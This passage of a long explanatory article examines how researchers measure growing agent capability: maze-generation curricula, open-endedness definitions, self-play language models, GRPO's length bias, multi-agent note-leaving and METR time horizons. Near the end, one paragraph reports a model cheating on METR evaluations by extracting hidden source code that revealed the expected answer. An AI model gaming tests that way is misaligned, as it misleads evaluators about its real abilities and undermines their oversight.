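| Random generation | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| PAIRED | 0.39 | 0.39 |

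PAIRED's figures come from the 2021 experiments, which had different limits on training and blocks, so the fairest comparison is between the other four. ACCEL's advantage is large and does not depend on the three mazes used for tuning. The averages are more reliable than the results for single mazes. On Maze, for example, ACCEL scored 0.72 and PLR 0.54, with standard errors of 0.24 and 0.19 from only five training runs each.

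### When complexity and transfer agree

In the 2022 maze experiments, ACCEL trained on levels with more blocks and longer paths than the other methods used, and its agents did best on unseen mazes. In 2021, improved PLR also combined complex training levels with good transfer. But PAIRED's longer mazes did not produce better agents than random generation, whose levels had not become more complex. Complex levels are therefore not enough to produce good transfer, and agents can transfer fairly well without training on increasingly complex levels.

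One likely explanation is the variety of the levels. PLR selects from random mazes and ACCEL makes random changes to many stored ones, so both can present demanding levels in many different layouts, whereas a learned generator can end up producing only one type. Mediratta and colleagues found that the randomness of PAIRED's generator collapsed before training ended, which left it with a narrow range of designs. They added a reward for varied choices and made other changes, such as having the main agent imitate the second one.

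With these changes, PAIRED performed about as well as ACCEL in the mazes and better than improved PLR in car racing. The weak 2021 result therefore came from how PAIRED was trained, and does not show that learned generators are a bad idea. The improvement also supports the explanation based on variety, though less directly, because some versions changed how the agent learned as well as which levels it saw.

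The ACCEL paper's lava experiment is another case in which the two measures disagreed. Agents had to reach a goal in a small grid without touching lava, and ACCEL quickly produced levels with more lava than the other methods did. Its agents did best on random grids with 20 lava tiles, with a success rate of 0.35 compared with 0.23 for random generation. But on a human-designed lava crossing, both succeeded only 5% of the time. The extra lava had prepared ACCEL's agents for more of the same kind of level, with no measurable benefit on the new design. (Training was short, at about 20 million steps, so a longer run might have helped.)

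The way complexity grows can matter more in one environment than in another. In the mazes, ACCEL did almost equally well whether it started from empty rooms or random mazes, so a steep rise in complexity from a simple start seems to have made little difference there. On walking terrain, starting with small obstacles raised its average return from 141 to 203.

### Averages, worst cases and new obstacles

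An average success rate can hide complete failure on some levels. An agent that always solves 90 levels out of 100 and never solves the other ten has the same 90% average as an agent that solves every level nine times out of ten.

The interquartile mean, which recent papers often report, can make such gaps even harder to see. It discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest. This keeps a few unusual training runs from skewing the score, but it can also discard the results from levels the agent cannot solve. ACCEL's interquartile mean on the unseen mazes was close to perfect, although its ordinary mean was 0.90.

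Since 2024, some researchers have also reported how an agent performs in its worst cases. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use conditional value at risk, a measure they take from Rutherford and colleagues. They sample a large set of problems and report the agent's success rate on the α% where it does worst. At α = 10, the two agents in the example would score 0% and 90%. In their experiments with pairs of levels and tasks, ACCEL and PLR did about equally well on average, but ACCEL did better on the hardest problems.

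A worst-case test should use only solvable levels. Otherwise, unsolvable levels fill the bottom of the ranking, where no agent can improve its score. This matters especially for randomly drawn pairs of level and task, which are often unsolvable.

Chance can also make the worst cases look worse than they are. If an agent has an 80% chance of solving any level on each attempt and gets ten attempts per level, the measured success rate on the 1% of levels with the worst results will be about 43%. The researcher should therefore use one set of attempts to identify the worst levels and another to measure the success rate on them.

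Rutherford and colleagues proposed choosing training levels by their learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. This score can also help locate the edge of an agent's ability. If the success rate on a level rises from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1 over three checkpoints, its learnability goes from 0 to 0.25 and back to 0. Because a score of 0 can mean that the agent always succeeds or that it always fails, the researcher has to report the success rate too. If the levels with the highest learnability come from later stages for each successive checkpoint, the edge of the agent's ability is moving. The ACCEL researchers saw something similar with their own estimate of learning potential, which for the last checkpoint was highest on late generations of levels.

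These scores show whether an agent can handle a new kind of problem only if the test contains one. One of ACCEL's walking experiments tested agents on stairs, which they had never seen in training, as well as on the stumps, gaps and rough ground they had trained with. At the end of training, they succeeded 44% of the time on stumps, 61% on gaps and 73% on rough ground, but only 12% on stairs. PLR's agents succeeded 2% of the time on stairs, so ACCEL had given its agents some ability that carried over, but most of their skill was specific to obstacles they had practised on.

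Stairs test general ability better than a taller stump does, though failing on them does not prove that the agent learned nothing new. As the hide-and-seek transfer tests showed, an agent can become more sophisticated in its own environment without doing much better elsewhere. To test whether an agent is becoming more sophisticated in mazes, a researcher could leave one kind of problem, such as loops or one-way doors, out of training and compare how well early and late checkpoints handle it. Improvement by the later checkpoints would be stronger evidence than success on another maze of the familiar type, because a practised habit would be less likely to explain it.

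### Definitions of open-endedness

Held-out tests cover only the problems their designers thought of, but an open-ended system should go beyond any fixed list, so researchers have looked for a general definition of open-endedness. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2026) discusses two definitions from 2024, one by Hughes and colleagues and one by Sigaud and colleagues. Both depend on whether an observer finds the things a system produces novel and learnable. They are novel if later ones are harder to predict than current ones, and learnable if seeing the current ones helps the observer predict later ones.

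Requiring both novelty and learnability rules out systems that repeat themselves, which are predictable but not novel, and pure noise, which gives the observer nothing to learn. ANNECS applies the same idea by counting only challenges that past agents had not mastered but that some agent can learn to solve.

Zhu and Van Roy object that novelty and learnability do not guarantee improvement. For example, a walking agent might keep inventing gaits, each a recognisable variation on earlier ones from which an observer could learn something, without ever walking faster or crossing a new obstacle.

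Their alternative measures how much useful information the agent needs. It applies to bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward whose average it does not know in advance. The bit-equivalent of an expected reward ρ is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to achieve it:

$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ \ge\ \rho} I(\theta;A)$$

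Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, and r̄_θ(A) is the average reward of action A. I(θ;A) is the mutual information between θ and A, which measures how closely the action depends on those facts. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose average bit-equivalent grows at least in proportion to time.

With eight slot machines, for example, the agent needs at most three bits to choose the best one, because three yes-or-no answers can identify any of the eight. It may learn each machine's payout to many decimal places, but the extra detail does not improve its choice. The useful information therefore stops growing, so no bandit with a fixed, finite number of actions is open-ended.

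Zhu and Van Roy also construct an open-ended bandit. It has infinitely many items, and on each turn the agent chooses any finite set of them. Each item's value comes from a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so only about 16% of items have positive value. An agent that knows nothing does best to choose no items and earn zero. If it knew the values of 100 items, it could choose the positive ones and expect to earn about 8.3 in total. A higher reward always requires knowing the values of more items, so there is no limit to how much useful information the agent can acquire.

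This definition answers the objection about improvement, because the information counts only if the agent needs it to earn more. But an agent can be open-ended without becoming more sophisticated. The agent in the example could keep finding good items and adding them to its set in the same way forever, and it would know more and earn more without learning to solve a new kind of problem.

The definition is also difficult to apply to the agents discussed so far. Zhu and Van Roy developed it only for bandits, in which an action does not change the situation the agent faces next, whereas every move in a maze changes it. Extending the definition to mazes would require a way to calculate the least information that any successful policy needs, which is much harder than checking whether a particular agent reaches the goal.

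## Language models: self-written tasks and longer reasoning

A language model trained by trial and reward is also an agent. Its levels are problems written as text, its actions are the tokens of its answers, and its reward usually depends on whether the final answer is right. Researchers have treated harder self-written tasks, longer answers and more elaborate documents as signs that such models are becoming more capable. All three signs can increase for other reasons, as wall counts and path lengths can.

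### A model that writes its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained language models on problems that the models wrote themselves, without any human-written questions or answers. A single model plays two roles. As the proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input for it. A Python interpreter runs the program and records the output, rejecting programs that crash, use forbidden modules or give different outputs on two runs. As the solver, the same model sees part of this record and has to supply the rest:

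- In a deduction task, it sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In an abduction task, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce that output.
- In an induction task, it sees a description and some pairs of inputs and outputs, and writes a program that must also work on hidden pairs.

The proposer is the generator in this system. The solver attempts each new task eight times, and the proposer's reward depends on the average success rate r̄:

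$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This reward is highest for tasks the solver barely manages, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a reward for moderate difficulty. One success in eight gives the proposer a reward of 0.875, four give 0.5 and seven give 0.125. The learnability score p(1 − p) would instead be highest at four successes. The reward therefore directly favours harder tasks as the solver improves, so we should expect difficulty to rise.

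### Scoring the complexity of a program

Zhao and colleagues also scored the proposed tasks for complexity and diversity, and they cite several standard measures of program complexity. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of decision points, such as conditions and loops, plus one. Halstead's measures count operators and the values they act on. Cognitive complexity gives extra weight to nested loops and conditions. A diversity score measures how much the tasks differ, for example by counting the edits needed to turn one program into another.

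These are environment statistics, and they can mislead just as a count of wall blocks can. One published example is an abduction task that the proposer described as needing "deep algorithmic reasoning". Its program takes a jumbled list, arranges numbers in a grid in a zigzag pattern and reads them back out. It has four conditions and five main loops, so its cyclomatic complexity is at least 10, compared with 1 for the program that started the process, which only returns its input.

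But the program's output depends only on the length of the list. Any list of 20 items, even 20 zeros, gives the required output, so the solver only has to find the length. The last step, which the program's comments describe as a possibly complex transformation, changes nothing. The task may still be hard for a small model, which has to work out the length from the output, but most of the code that raises the score adds little to that difficulty.

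The problem extends beyond this system. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys training environments for language models and concludes that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment is correct, but have done too little to measure its complexity and diversity.

### Whether the tasks became harder

A more direct test is to give tasks from different stages of training to the same solver. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, did this with 800 deduction questions from one of these training runs. Both the trained model and the original model answered each question eight times. The later questions had lower success rates and longer answers. Because the solvers were fixed, the questions must have become harder for them.

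This still leaves open how much of the increase came from the proposer's reward. The process began with a program that does nothing, and almost any other program is more complex. The proposer also sees six earlier tasks each time and is told to write something different. A model that never learned might write longer and stranger programs over time for that reason alone.

Drift of this kind would be easy to measure, because the store of past tasks accepts every valid program, whatever reward it earned. A researcher could run the proposer with its original weights, let the store fill up in the same way, and give tasks from each stage to a fixed solver. Any increase in difficulty would be drift. In a second control, the researcher could keep training the proposer but shuffle its rewards among the tasks in each batch, so that its weights still update but without a preference for hard tasks.

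One experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes close to the first control. They trained only the solver and prompted the current model for new tasks without rewarding it for them. On outside benchmarks, the original model averaged 39.8, the solver-only version 45.4 and the full system 46.8. About four fifths of the gain came without any reward for proposing good tasks. The experiment does not measure drift, though, because training the solver changes the weights that the proposer uses.

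Chae and colleagues tried a different reward for the proposer, one that is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. R-Zero, another self-play system from 2025, had used this reward successfully. In Chae and colleagues' system, it lowered the final validation accuracy by 2%, which also suggests that the proposer's exact reward was not the main source of the gains.

### Whether the model became better

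Scores on outside benchmarks did rise, even though the models had practised only on programs they had written themselves. The table gives averages over three coding and six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Coding, before and after | Mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion parameters | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
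| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

The large gains in mathematics are the best evidence that the training taught something general. By comparison, models that other groups trained on human-selected coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics.

The "before" scores can mislead, however, because a language model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to ability. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with different templates, the fixed text placed around each question. It averaged 38.2 on five mathematics benchmarks with only the question, 26.5 with the template designed for its model family, and 0.0 with the template used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A training run that started with the last template and ended at 38 would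 appear to show a large improvement, but the model would only have recovered an ability it already had. Evaluators should therefore test the original model with several templates and use its best score as the baseline.

Even with a fair baseline, a higher score may reflect greater reliability rather than an ability to solve new problems. Researchers test for this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Suppose a test has ten problems. On each attempt, the original model has a 20% chance of solving any of eight problems and no chance of solving the other two. The trained model always solves six of those eight and never solves the other four. With one attempt per problem, the original model scores 16% and the trained model scores 60%. With 100 attempts, the original scores 80% and the trained model still scores 60%. In this example, training has made the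 model much more useful but has not enabled it to solve any new problems.

Chae and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. The trained models did better when given few attempts and the original models did better when given many, although the original models' advantage was not statistically significant. They conclude that self-play mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find. In the terms used for mazes, this is a gain in reliability rather than sophistication.

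Guessing weakens this conclusion, because a model given many attempts can get the right answer by chance. Answers in AIME, one of the competitions Chae and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. Guessing is much less of a problem in their coding tests. Their theoretical argument, that self-play can't reach solutions to which the original model gives no probability, applies to few solutions, because a language model gives nearly every possible text some probability, however small. Raising the chance of a solution from one in a billion to one in ten would in practice be a new ability. Their experiments covered models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about what much larger models can learn in this way.

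### Longer answers as a sign of reasoning

The best-known measure that rises as language models train is the length of their answers. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, a model that has only learned to continue text. According to Liu and colleagues, its answers grew steadily longer as its reasoning improved, and it began to stop and reconsider its own work, a behaviour that became known as the "aha moment". Many researchers took the longer answers as a sign that more advanced reasoning was emerging.

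Liu and colleagues point to another possible cause in the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers and gives each a reward R, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then calculates each answer's advantage, which is how much better or worse it did than the rest of the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

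A positive advantage makes the tokens in that answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. But GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. In a group of four answers, two right and two wrong, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every advantage is either +1 or −1. The effect on each token is then:

| Answer | Advantage | Weight per token in GRPO | Weight per token in the corrected version |
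|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 | −0.5 |
| Right, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 | +0.5 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 | +0.5 |

(Only comparisons within a column matter, because the overall scale depends on other settings.)

The two wrong answers receive the same total penalty, but GRPO spreads it over ten times as many tokens in the longer one. This discourages each of its tokens only a tenth as strongly, so training tends to remove short wrong answers and leave long ones. Among right answers, the bias favours short ones. Whether answers grow or shrink overall therefore depends partly on how often the model is wrong.

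The corrected version, called Dr. GRPO, drops the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If one answer in eight is right, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 when half are right. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the figures are 0.875 and 0.5.

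With the corrected objective, wrong answers stopped growing steadily longer and the models reasoned about as well as before, so at least part of the growth in length under GRPO did not improve the results. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way for 27 hours on eight graphics processors. It solved 43.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, the best result at the time for a model of that size and type.

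Two other papers support parts of this account. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a different training method with the same bias produced longer answers when the training used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared how much right and wrong answers contribute to learning, and found the same pattern in performance with the corrected objective. The bias can evidently change how much a model writes without changing which training data helps it.

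These findings don't prove that the bias caused the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers, because nobody in these studies retrained that model with the corrected objective. Other groups have seen answers grow with different algorithms, but Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in several popular implementations of PPO, the older algorithm, so those results don't necessarily rule out the bias as a cause.

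The objective Zhao and colleagues give for their self-play system also includes this division. Their solver's answers grew longer on all three kinds of task, and most on abduction, where the model tries inputs until one works. Trial and error could plausibly explain this, but the bias would also lengthen answers most on tasks the model often gets wrong. Plotting the lengths of right and wrong answers separately would help distinguish these explanations. A researcher could also repeat the run with an objective that gives every token equal weight. Li and colleagues explain that DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, does this within each group by dividing by the group's total number of tokens.

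### Reflection before and after training

Liu and colleagues tested whether self-reflection was new by giving 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero. They searched the responses for reflective passages using a list of keywords and checked the results with another language model. The base model already produced a fair number of these passages, with remarks such as "Wait, I'm overthinking." Nearly all the other base models they tested did too.

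The base model already reflected, and training made R1-Zero do so more often, but Liu and colleagues found that answers with reflection were not necessarily more accurate. Counting words such as "wait" doesn't measure whether reflection achieved anything, just as the distance that boxes moved in hide-and-seek doesn't measure whether moving them did. The forced-mistake test suggested earlier for mazes would be better. If later checkpoints more often repair an error inserted into a solution, reflection has become more useful.

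Longer answers can also appear less accurate even when extra reasoning helps, because a model may write more on harder questions. The trained model in Chae and colleagues' experiment did this much more than the original model. In an invented example, a model gets an easy question right 90% of the time with 200 tokens and 95% with 400, and a hard question right 20% of the time with 1,000 tokens and 40% with 2,000. Longer reasoning helps with both questions, but if a researcher pools an equal number of answers of each length, those under 500 tokens are right 92.5% of the time and those over 500 only 30%.

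Extra reasoning can help a model. In the counting experiments of Sinha and colleagues, models that reasoned in writing completed much longer tasks than those that did not. To test whether training has taught a model to reason better, a researcher can give each checkpoint the same questions with several token limits. An improvement at every limit would suggest that the model has become better in general. If only the later checkpoints benefit from the higher limits, they have learned to use the extra length.

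### A world in which models leave notes

Some researchers have looked for growing complexity in what language models make together. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a grid of 50 by 50 cells where 20 language-model agents look for food, exchange messages and have offspring. An agent lives for at most 100 timesteps, but it can leave artefacts, which are short texts that remain after their author dies. Other agents can read, edit and build on them. Some artefacts gave the location of food, others set out rules for sharing energy, and a few were political manifestos.

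The underlying model's weights never change, so any growth in complexity has to come from the texts, the messages and the changing population. To test the role of the texts, the researchers included a condition called Inert, in which agents could write texts but could not see or use them afterwards. This is similar to a null model, because agents keep writing but can't build on what others wrote.

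The complexity score for artefacts combines four measures: how sophisticated the vocabulary is, how far the text compresses, how improbable it is under a language model, and how deeply its sentences are nested. The table shows averages over five runs for four of the eight conditions. Core is the standard setup, Creative adds an instruction to be creative, and Abundance provides plenty of food and a longer record of recent events.

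| Condition | Timesteps before the run ended | Artefacts per agent | Highly novel artefacts | Complexity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 1,671 | 5.3 | 0.21% | 0.68 |
| Creative | 108 | 9.6 | 0.19% | 0.73 |
| Abundance | 419 | 3.7 | 1.06% | 0.63 |
| Inert | 2,251 | 3.3 | 0.12% | 0.60 |

Artefacts were more complex in Core than in Inert, which fits the idea that agents build on earlier work. But the highest score came from Creative, where the agents neglected food and the population died out after little more than one lifetime. That left hardly any time for a culture to accumulate, so the instruction to be creative is a more likely cause of the high score. In another condition, where agents could use one another's artefacts but creating them used energy, the score was 0.60, the same as in Inert. The score is therefore not a reliable measure of whether agents build on earlier work.

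These scores are also averages over whole runs, so they don't show whether artefacts became more complex over time. Plotting complexity against the timestep of creation, with the Inert runs on the same plot, would show this. Two of the four measures could also rise without the artefacts getting better. For example, an agent inserted a Chinese phrase into an English manifesto, which probably made the text less predictable.

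The evidence for accumulation is stronger in the artefacts' family trees. A language model examined what each artefact's author had seen and judged which earlier artefacts had influenced the new one. The longest chains of influence averaged 175 artefacts in Core and 102 in Abundance. The researchers conclude that agents in Abundance rarely built on earlier work systematically, but the Core runs lasted four times as long. Dividing the average chain length by the run length gives about 10 links per 100 timesteps in Core and 24 in Abundance, so the chains grew faster in Abundance.

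Chains were short in Inert, but this was nearly inevitable because agents could not be influenced by artefacts they could not see. A more informative control would let agents read artefacts from a different run. They would have as much to read as agents in Core and might imitate the style, but their own work could not accumulate. If complexity were still higher in Core, building on a shared history would explain the difference much better than having more text to copy.

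The agents did use the artefacts. On average, 41% of the agents in an artefact's community read it, compared with 6% of those outside. Records of shared knowledge and division of labour were least common in Inert. *TerraLingua* is therefore good evidence that persistent notes change how a group of agents behaves, but weaker evidence that the notes become steadily more sophisticated.

### Training in thousands of synthetic worlds

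In *Agent-World* (2026), Dong, Lu and colleagues trained agents. They used language models to build 1,978 environments from databases found on the web, with 19,822 tools for reading and changing the data. One method of creating tasks is to take a random walk through the tools, preferring steps where one tool needs the output of another, and then write a request that requires those steps.

To make tasks harder, Dong and colleagues lengthen the walk, include more steps that don't depend on each other, and remove hints about which tools to use. The first two changes can make a task longer without making any step harder, for example by asking for the weather in more cities, but removing the hints forces the agent to work out the procedure for itself. All the tasks take at least 7 turns, and the average is over 20. A strong commercial model solved most of them in only one of ten attempts. This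 result does not show which of the three changes made the tasks difficult for that model.

Dong and colleagues report reward and entropy during training. Entropy measures how unpredictable the agent's choices are. An agent that picks equally among four options has an entropy of 2 bits, while one that picks one option 97% of the time and each of the others 1% has about 0.24 bits. Reward rose for agents with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and entropy rose slowly. The researchers take this as a sign that the agents kept exploring new ways of using the tools.

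The rise in entropy is notable because entropy had fallen in the self-play runs that Chae and colleagues studied. A rise in both measures is also more informative than a rise in entropy alone, which could mean that the agent was becoming more random. But one training setting may have contributed. The algorithm limits how much each update can change a token's probability, and Dong and colleagues allowed larger increases than decreases. DAPO introduced separate limits for increases and decreases partly to stop entropy from collapsing. Entropy can also rise whether the agent finds a new strategy or a new way of wording an old one, so counting the different sequences of tools that led to success would help to tell these apart.

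Their objective still divides by the length of the answer, which here includes the whole interaction with the tools. A failed attempt of 40 turns may therefore receive a much smaller penalty per token than one of 7. If the agents' attempts became longer during training, this bias could be one reason.

Scores on outside benchmarks rose substantially. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, the 8-billion-parameter agent scored 61.8%, compared with 26.2% for the original model, Qwen3-8B. However, the agent had first learned to imitate 40,000 examples produced by a stronger model, so the gain can't all be credited to reinforcement learning. The same problem affects the curve showing better results with more environments. The average score rises from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them, but the 18.4% is the score of the original Qwen3-8B, before any imitation.

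In each round of the experiment most relevant to claims of growing ability, another language model analyses the agent's failures in a set of test environments and writes new tasks aimed at those weaknesses, and the agent then trains on them. The 14-billion-parameter agent's score on a set of database tasks rose from 29.5% to 36.3% after one round and to 38.1% after a second. Its score on BFCL V4, a general test of tool use, rose from 52.4% to 54.9% and then to 55.8%.

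These gains show that the agent kept improving on tasks outside the loop, which a rising training reward can't show. But each round also added training, and the comparison is with the agent before the loop began, so the extra training alone might explain the gains. To test whether targeting the agent's weaknesses helped, a second agent should train for just as long on new tasks chosen at random. If the second agent improves equally, the gains came from more practice, not from diagnosing the first agent's failures.

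## Task length in human working time

The best-known length measure for released language models is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the human working time of the tasks that a model completes with 50% success. Unlike solved path length, it uses a fixed set of tasks, measures human effort instead of moves, and compares models released over several years instead of following one training run.

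Because the tasks are fixed, a generator cannot raise the score by producing longer ones. But successive models differ in size, training data and tools, so the trend does not show which of these caused it.

### From a stopwatch to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long people take to do it. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives one slow person less influence than the ordinary average would. For example, if three people take 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 70. For tasks without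 reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or the times of people who were checking that the task worked.

The model then attempts each task six times, using software that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time, which can be written as

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

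Here t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of t reduces the odds of success by the same factor.

Suppose a model attempts four tasks of each length below, five times each:

| Human time | Successes in 20 attempts | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 19 | 95% |
| 16 minutes | 16 | 81% |
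| 64 minutes | 10 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 4 | 19% |
| 1,024 minutes | 1 | 5% |

The best fit has h = 64 minutes and β = 1.03, so the model's 50% horizon is 64 minutes. Its 80% horizon is 17 minutes, the task length at which (t/h)^β equals 1/4. Both horizons are in human working time. The model itself may take less time, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

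Unlike a count of moves, human time doesn't make a task long if a person can quickly automate it. The 20-disk Tower of Hanoi would take a person more than 290 hours at one disk per second, but a professional with a computer could write a program for it in minutes. METR also requires a task to be a coherent unit of work, so a task can't be lengthened in the simplest way, by adding more of the same. It would treat 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up.

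### The trend and its ceiling

In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024, and that OpenAI's o3 had reached about 110 minutes. They calculated that, if the trend continued and carried over to real software work, AI systems would within five years be able to automate many tasks that take people a month. They attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, and better logical reasoning and tool use. Greater reliability need not involve any new kind of ability, while the other improvements might, and the horizon combines them all in one number.

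Later readings rose quickly, but their uncertainty rose too. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with an estimate of about 12 hours and an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Going from o3's 110 minutes to 12 hours in about ten months means a doubling every 3.7 months. With the ends of the interval for Opus 4.6, the doubling time could be anything from 1.9 to 6.5 months. (The task suite also changed in between, so the comparison is rough.)

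The interval is so wide because METR had few long tasks. Cotra notes that the human times for these are more often guesses. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models of late 2025. In the worked example, the horizon would rise from 64 to 94 minutes if the model went from always failing one of the four 256-minute tasks to always solving it. A developer could also raise its model's score by training on similar machine-learning and cybersecurity problems.

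METR's January 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR (2026) acknowledged that the latest models already failed relatively few of them. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Cheating made time horizons even harder to interpret. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train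 a small language model quickly.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the fuller revision that METR published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the revision adds more open-ended tasks and tasks with estimated human times far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement than at coding. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The longer tasks extend the range of difficulty the suite can measure, but their human times are estimates, so the problem of missing timings remains.

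### Does failure come at a constant rate?

An agent might have the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate would then be

$$p(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

so h would be a half-life, and every additional h minutes would halve the chance of success. This is the per-step reliability formula with minutes in place of steps. The philosopher Toby Ord tested it on METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) and found that it could explain how success declined with length across the original 170 tasks. Ord suggests that longer tasks may consist of more subtasks, with failure at any one of them ruining the whole. Whether the same rule holds for other kinds of task remained an open question.

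If the rule is right, every agent's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. The measured 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to METR's report as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). GPT-5 therefore failed more often on short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict.

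On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had a half-life of 137 minutes, it would have succeeded in all six attempts on at most 7% of them and failed all six on at most 5%. Its failure rate must therefore have varied greatly from task to task, though the rate could still be constant within each task. A mixture of high and low rates would lower success on short tasks and raise it on long ones, which fits the low 80% figure.

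A longer horizon can reflect fewer accidental failures or new abilities. If failures were random accidents, a model could double its horizon by halving its accident rate. But a model that fails the same task every time probably lacks something the task needs, unless the task itself is broken. A researcher comparing two releases could separately count the tasks that went from no successes to regular success and those that went from occasional to regular success. The first group is better evidence of new abilities, although six attempts are too few to be sure, because a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt fails all six 53% of the time.

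The choice of success rate also matters to anyone who wants to rely on the model. GPT-5's logistic curve crosses 50% at 137 minutes and 80% at 25 minutes, and extending it to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It argues that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so a horizon at a higher success rate would probably show a similar trend. This is a reasonable defence of the growth rate, but the 50% horizon is still not a guide to what a model can do without supervision.

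### Size and difficulty in one number

Human time does not separate a task's size from its difficulty. Checking a long list of records and finding one subtle mistake in a proof may both take an afternoon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes this point, noting that repetitiveness, the number of subtasks and intrinsic difficulty all lengthen human time. It also points out that people become less reliable on longer and harder tasks. People could therefore also fail a test that required a model to succeed half the time at every task length.

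Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, measured how well human time predicts difficulty for models. They applied a method from educational testing to results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, estimating each system's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of successes. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but outside this range it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

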